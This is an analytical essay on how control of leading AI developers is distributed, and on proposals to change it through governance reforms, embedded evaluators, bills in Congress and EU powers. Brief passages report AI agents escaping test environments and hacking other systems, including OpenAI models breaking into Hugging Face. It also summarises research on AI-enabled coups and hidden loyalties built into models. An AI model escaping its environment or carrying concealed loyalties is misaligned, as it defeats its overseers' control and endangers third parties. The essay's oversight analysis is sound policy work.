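*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) begins to measure the connections among AI companies. The researchers searched for public documents about 36 model developers, then used a language model to extract investments, supply deals, partnerships and other ties from more than 13,000 of them. The most connected 10% of companies in the resulting network accounted for about 80% of the ties. When the organizations were sorted into clusters, Nvidia had 165 computing links outside its own cluster, compared with 48 for AMD, the next highest.

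The study counts ties rather than money, so a trial project can count as much as a contract worth billions. That helps explain why even its most concentrated layer, computing hardware, has an HHI of only about 540 on the usual 10,000-point scale. Because the study searched for news about model developers, it may also make those companies look more central than they are.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising as the network grows, but their evidence is mixed. Ties have become more unequally distributed since late 2023, yet the number of companies with equal shares that would produce the same HHI has also risen, which points to less concentration. Both can happen when many small companies join a network, because the new companies increase inequality without giving the leaders a larger share.

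### How many people and bodies hold control

Market shares, however accurate, do not show how many people can direct the companies. The count here covers the five leading American developers, or the parent company where a developer is part of a larger one. It includes anyone who can cast a majority of a company's general votes or appoint a majority of its directors. If nobody can do either alone, it includes the smallest group of holders who can do so together. A trust, foundation or company counts as one holder, however many members it has.

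| Developer | Majority of general votes | Power to appoint most directors | People needed to use that power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The founders' company | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of seven founders for general votes; three of four trustees for directors |
| OpenAI | No known holder | The OpenAI Foundation | Six of 11 Foundation directors |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Page and Brin together | The same two | Both |
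| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | One |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Musk | Musk | One |

By this rule, seven holders have formal control: Page, Brin, Zuckerberg, Musk, the founders' company, the Trust and the Foundation. Counting every founder, trustee and Foundation director, 26 people exercise that control. If everyone votes, 13 of them are enough to choose most of the directors at all five companies. This assumes the Trust gets the additional approval it needs for one of its four seats.

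Adding the Chinese developers DeepSeek and ByteDance raises the number of holders to nine, if Zhang Yiming holds a majority of ByteDance's votes, as reports say. Alibaba's Partnership does not qualify because it nominates most directors but shareholders elect them.

The count covers only formal control. It excludes suppliers and employees who could force a company to change course, and it includes trustees who may never oppose management. The count and the HHI also change for different reasons. If a sixth developer reached the frontier under a founder with a majority of the votes, the market would become less concentrated, but only one more person would hold control. If Meta adopted one vote per share, Zuckerberg could lose his majority without any change in Meta's market share.

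## Proposals to change who holds control

Seven holders formally control the five leading American developers. Some proposals would replace these holders or limit what they can do alone. Others would leave them in place but give outsiders better information, loosen suppliers' contracts, or let a government stop a release. As of December 2026, most are still proposals, but the EU already has new powers over AI models, and outside evaluators have started work inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

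### Time limits on founders' extra votes

A time-based sunset clause would turn founders' high-vote shares into ordinary ones after a set number of years, so other shareholders could eventually replace the directors. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require newly listed companies to do this within seven years of listing. Bebchuk and Kastiel would let shareholders unconnected to the founder extend the extra votes. SpaceX and Anthropic listed in 2026 without a time-based sunset clause.

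A seven-year rule would have ended Google's extra votes in 2011 and Facebook's in 2019, and it would end SpaceX's and Anthropic's in 2033. Musk's large stake would still make him hard to outvote at SpaceX. Anthropic's founders would drop from a majority of the general votes to about 14% if they kept all their shares, but the Trust would still elect four of the seven directors.

A fixed end date for founder control could fall at a bad moment, and a founder nearing it may rush a project or sell the company first. Letting shareholders vote for an extension answers much of this objection, because they can keep a founder they trust. But judging by their votes on AI at Meta and Alphabet, outside shareholders might not use their new power to prevent a reckless release.

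### Seats and index rules for outside shareholders

Bebchuk and Hamdani proposed a milder change in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017). Public investors would elect some of the independent directors, or at least be able to veto them, while the founder kept a majority of the board. Italy already requires listed companies to reserve at least one board seat for a minority shareholders' candidate. None of the five American developers or their parents reserves a seat for outside shareholders.

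A single director could not outvote the rest of the board, so would do little to stop a founder from releasing a model. But that director would see the same papers as the others and could object on the record. This would be most useful when a founder has a stake on both sides of a deal, as Musk did when SpaceX bought xAI.

Stock index providers can also put pressure on companies with unequal voting rights by excluding them. Funds that track an index must buy the shares in it, so exclusion reduces demand for a company's shares. In 2017, S&P stopped adding companies with several share classes to the S&P 500, but it dropped the rule in 2023. FTSE Russell, another index provider, generally requires public investors to hold more than 5% of a company's votes, a threshold that even a company with a dominant founder can often meet.

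Exclusion also means savers miss the returns if an excluded company does well. Supporters answer that savers lose more in the long run when nobody can remove a bad founder. Competition between index providers is a bigger difficulty, because funds want an index that includes the largest companies. An exclusion rule would probably work only if all the main providers adopted it together.

### Delaware and Texas move the other way

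Delaware law became more favourable to controlling shareholders in March 2025, when the state made it harder to challenge deals between a company and whoever controls it. Lawsuits over most such deals now cannot succeed if either a committee of independent directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders approves the deal. Companies previously needed both approvals for this protection, and they still do for a deal that takes the company private.

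In 2024 Delaware also authorized contracts that give a shareholder veto rights, after a judge struck down many of the vetoes that the investment bank Moelis had granted its founder. In May 2025 Texas passed laws that let companies require shareholders to hold a large stake before they can sue or put proposals on the ballot. SpaceX set its 3% minimums under those laws.

Supporters say these changes make the law more predictable and discourage lawsuits that mainly benefit lawyers. Delaware also wanted to stop companies from leaving. Musk moved SpaceX's legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled his pay package at Tesla. Competition between states makes a state sunset law unlikely to work, because a founder who dislikes it usually has the votes to move the company. A federal law or a rule of the main stock exchanges would be much harder to avoid.

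### Publishing the agreements behind the charters

In October 2026, loops called on Anthropic to publish the Trust's agreement and a separate voting agreement. The Trust appears to be a party to the voting agreement, which could restrict whom it appoints as directors. The charter in force at the time also required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Outsiders would need the full texts to judge how well these protections work together.

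Publishing the agreements would let investors, employees and journalists see, before a crisis, who can override whom, though it would not change who holds the votes. A company concerned about confidential terms could redact prices and personal details. It could also object that a hostile investor might study the agreements for weaknesses, but a safeguard that fails once people understand it offers little protection. Anthropic has since disclosed some of this information by summarizing the Trust's rules in its prospectus.

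At OpenAI, the equivalent documents are the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right and the board resolution that defines its role. Aguilar and Bracy's coalition wants the Securities and Exchange Commission to require fuller disclosure before OpenAI lists. The two say that OpenAI would be the first charity-controlled company to go public, and that the Commission has proposed requiring less disclosure from companies that list at higher valuations, which would make full disclosure less likely from the developers that matter most.

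### Letting more people enforce a public purpose

Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue Anthropic's or OpenAI's directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. Delaware could give that right to others. The Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, a template that many other states have followed, lets a company name additional people who can sue in its charter or bylaws. Under such a rule, a developer could name a university, a consumer group or its own safety staff.

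The usual objection to letting many groups sue is that they would have conflicting ideas of the public good, and directors would spend their time on lawsuits instead of safety. A narrower proposal would give the right to sue to one public official. California and Delaware already give their attorneys general this role for charities, which is why they could impose conditions on OpenAI's conversion. Anthropic is not controlled by a charity, so the attorneys general have less power over its mission.

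None of the recent changes to Delaware law described above extends enforcement to the public. A new right to sue would achieve little unless Delaware also narrowed the safe harbour for informed, unconflicted directors.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Directors, trustees and regulators depend on companies for most of their information about dangerous models. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer but report to the public, could reduce that dependence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

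Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without risking a veto, but Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information.

The first large test of this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

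Readers therefore know how much they are missing but must trust METR's judgement. The report came out two weeks before Anthropic listed and alarmed many people by suggesting that AI had greatly sped up the company's research, so the evaluators did not simply protect Anthropic from bad publicity.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. This goes further than OpenAI's practice since GPT-4 of letting outsiders test early versions of its models before release, mostly to measure a particular ability or risk.

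In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a building with employees of AI developers. Gyges says that under the standards that apply to accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself from auditing Anthropic.

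Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate, but this rule does not address friendships between evaluators and the company's staff. Few people outside the small community they share can currently do the work, and an auditor who does not understand the models would be worse than one with friends at the company. Using several evaluators reduces dependence on any one group's loyalties. It also helps if evaluators can compare companies, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

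Revocable access is a harder problem, and only the law can solve it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff argued in September that every company should be required to have independent monitors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Neither step gives evaluators the power to halt a release, so they still have to persuade a chief executive, a board or a government to act on their findings.

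### Protection for employees who report dangers

Employees often know about a danger before any evaluator does, but they can lose their jobs for speaking up. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, one of whom said it was "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". The statement alone does not establish why OpenAI fired them, but others at the company may now hesitate to raise concerns.

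California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some of these employees since January 2026. Developers may not punish staff responsible for assessing or managing the gravest risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to someone inside the company who can act on it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their officers and directors, so directors depend less on what executives tell them.

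The main gap is that an engineer with other duties may notice a problem without qualifying for the special protection. Extending that protection to all staff and contractors would close the gap, but companies fear that more people would leak trade secrets. A law can limit this risk by protecting reports to officials and directors but not public disclosure. A federal discussion draft of June 2026 included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, but it did not become law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will influence AI rules elsewhere, so its treatment of whistleblowers could matter beyond the state.

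### Limits on suppliers' stakes and contracts

Other proposals would weaken cloud and chip companies' contractual control over developers. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman recommend applying the rules that American law has long used for railways, banks and telephone networks. These include separating one layer of the industry from another and requiring companies to serve all customers on equal terms.

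A cap on suppliers' stakes would limit companies such as Amazon and Google, but it would also cut off a large source of money for independent developers. Google could still fund DeepMind from its profits, so a cap alone might strengthen the developers that platform companies already own.

A better rule would restrict the contract terms that give suppliers influence, such as exclusivity and payments that depend on growth, but not investment itself. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights over OpenAI without such a rule, but only after OpenAI had found other suppliers. No American or European law bans these terms for AI developers in general, though competition authorities can challenge particular contracts.

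Full separation would go further by forbidding one company to own both a large cloud business and a frontier developer. Google would have to give up either its cloud business or DeepMind. The US Congress imposed a similar rule on railways in 1906, barring them from carrying most goods they had produced themselves so that they could not favour their own coal over a competitor's.

An independent DeepMind would lose Google's steady funding and have to seek money from the same investors as OpenAI. Equal-treatment rules would be less disruptive, because Google could keep DeepMind but would have to offer outside developers chips on terms comparable to DeepMind's. Regulators would find this hard to enforce during a chip shortage, since Google openly plans capacity for DeepMind before anyone else. Neither proposal is close to becoming law in the United States.

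Interoperability rules make it easier to leave a supplier. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to help customers switch, and from January 2027 it will ban switching charges. The rules can save a developer money and effort, but the developer still has to find spare chips elsewhere.

### Public computing power and public developers

A government could also provide an alternative to private suppliers. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Since 2024, the US National Science Foundation has run a pilot that gives researchers access to computing power and models. In Switzerland, public universities and the national supercomputing centre released their own open model, Apertus, in 2025.

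The EU has the largest plan. In February 2025 the Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced AI chips. If each chip did the work of 2.5 Nvidia H100s, a gigafactory would have the equivalent of 250,000 H100s. OpenAI used about seven times that much computing power in December 2025, and it planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, more than twice the EU fund.

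Public money on this scale can support universities, smaller companies and independent safety tests, but it is too little to build frontier models. A government that spent enough to compete would control a frontier developer as well as an army and a police force. Supporters can reasonably reply that a public developer could have an independent board, published rules and open weights. These safeguards would need to remain effective after a change of government, much as Anthropic's Trust has to remain effective in a dispute with the founders.

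### Three bills in Congress

The most direct proposals would leave ownership unchanged and give the US government a veto over model releases. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Most distinctive power | Sponsors | Status on 4 December 2026 |
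| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Approval before any advanced model's release | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Announced on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | Power to block models, without binding federal safety standards | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Revised text released in November |

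Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which matters because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. It would also let the government require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which would in effect ban fully automated research. When her office released an outline on 19 November, Jacobs compared the bill with the present situation, in which "the companies write their own rules".

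All three bills would leave stronger state laws in force. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). By contrast, the earlier FRONTIER Act (July) would have taken precedence over new state laws in several of these areas, as the Foundation for American Innovation, which supported it, explains.

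The July version had three Republican sponsors, including its co-leader, Jay Obernolte, according to his office. He has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Sponsors may therefore have to choose between keeping state laws and winning Republican votes.

The bills also differ on who should do the testing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, favours a competitive market of verifiers, in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank commenting on an earlier blueprint, points out that government testing could be faster and more independent, given that there are only about five frontier developers. Verifiers competing for developers' business may also become lenient to keep clients, unless the government chooses them or checks their work.

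The institute says that a rule requiring government tests before release can only be as effective as the agency that runs them. That agency, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every frontier model. Otherwise, companies would either wait for months or release models after a superficial check.

Timing is the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem, according to Hashim and colleagues. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, or in July 2028 if that happened in January 2027. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced, although Democrats will then control Congress.

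### Other plans for shutdowns and bans

Another proposal, from Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were also negotiating a draft that would let the federal government block models and would override state laws. A bill unveiled by Senator Bernie Sanders goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

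Companies are trying to shape the legislation. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Congress has so far been slow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

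States may act sooner. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November, California announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in the state, so a state order could reach their staff and offices directly.

### The European Union's powers

The European Commission already has some of the authority that Congress is debating. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on its annualized third-quarter revenue, Anthropic's largest possible fine would be about $2 billion.

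The Commission cannot choose a developer's directors, but a board has reason to heed it because the company could lose the European market. This power is most clearly limited for models that a company has not released. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could keep a dangerous model off the market but could do little about its use inside the developer's laboratory.

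### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments are also customers, and may want developers to place fewer restrictions on how their models are used. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. This label normally applies to suppliers that might sabotage or spy on defence systems, and it can exclude a company's products from defence work.

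In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

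The Pentagon has serious reasons to object to Anthropic's limits. Voters elect the government, not Anthropic's founders, to decide how to defend the country, and an army cannot rely on a tool that its maker might change during a war. But the Pentagon could have bought from Google or OpenAI, which agreed to fewer limits, without penalizing Anthropic. If the designation survives, other developers will know that limiting military use can bring penalties beyond a lost contract.

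### Guarding against a seizure of power

The proposals above mostly address the danger of careless or greedy decisions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a more extreme danger, that a few people could use AI to take over a country. The plotters could be leaders of an AI company, military officers or a head of state.

In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials could refuse. The report describes three ways in which advanced AI could remove that obstacle. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone. A small group could have sole access to abilities such as hacking or weapons design while everyone else had weaker models.

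In 2023 OpenAI's employees could overrule its board because the company needed them. If AI systems did most of the research, neither a founder nor a board would have to fear a walkout. The employees' vote at Anthropic would also protect the Trust less if the company needed few of its employees.

The report recommends that developers train their models to refuse to help with a coup, check them for hidden loyalties, and protect them against tampering, even by senior staff. It also recommends that developers share information about new capabilities and give several independent groups access to them. It says governments should buy military AI from more than one provider and ensure that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. It advises against merging AI development into a single national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

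Wider access conflicts with security because each additional user could leak or misuse a dangerous capability. The answer may be to share access with a few bodies with different interests, such as a legislature, a court-appointed monitor and a rival developer, instead of the public. Detecting hidden loyalties is a harder problem, because nobody has a reliable test for a loyalty that a skilled insider has hidden well in a model. METR's experience with redactions also suggests that companies will resist showing outsiders everything about how they train models. Embedded evaluators could carry out such checks, but none of the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, centres on hidden loyalties.

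### Whether the regulator becomes the new controller

A Commerce Secretary with the power to block models would have authority over all five leading American developers, which no founder has. The president appoints the secretary and can dismiss them, so an administration could approve a friendly company's models quickly and delay a critic's, or demand looser limits on surveillance in return for a licence. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is evidence that this risk is real.

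The risk depends on what powers the official has, however. An official who can only say no cannot make a company build a weapon or train a model to obey the president. The risk grows when the official can also set conditions, as under the SAFE AI Act, or when the government owns the developer. Laws can reduce it by requiring written reasons, fast appeals to a court and reports to Congress, and by assigning tests to people the secretary cannot easily dismiss. Jacobs' office promises due process along with strong oversight, but the protection will depend on the bill's final wording.

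Several independent vetoes are safer than one, but they also block more safe models. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly approve a dangerous model 30% of the time and wrongly block a safe one 10% of the time. If two reviewers make independent mistakes and both must approve, a dangerous model gets through only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), but a safe one is blocked 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The benefit shrinks if both reviewers rely on the same evidence from the company or answer to the same politician.

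This favours dividing authority between bodies that different people appoint. Keeping state laws in force divides it within the United States, because a president cannot dismiss California's attorney general, and the EU's powers divide it across borders. Dividing authority would not stop a government from misusing a model it already had. Only limits on how the model is used could do that, and in the dispute over Claude the government refused to accept them.
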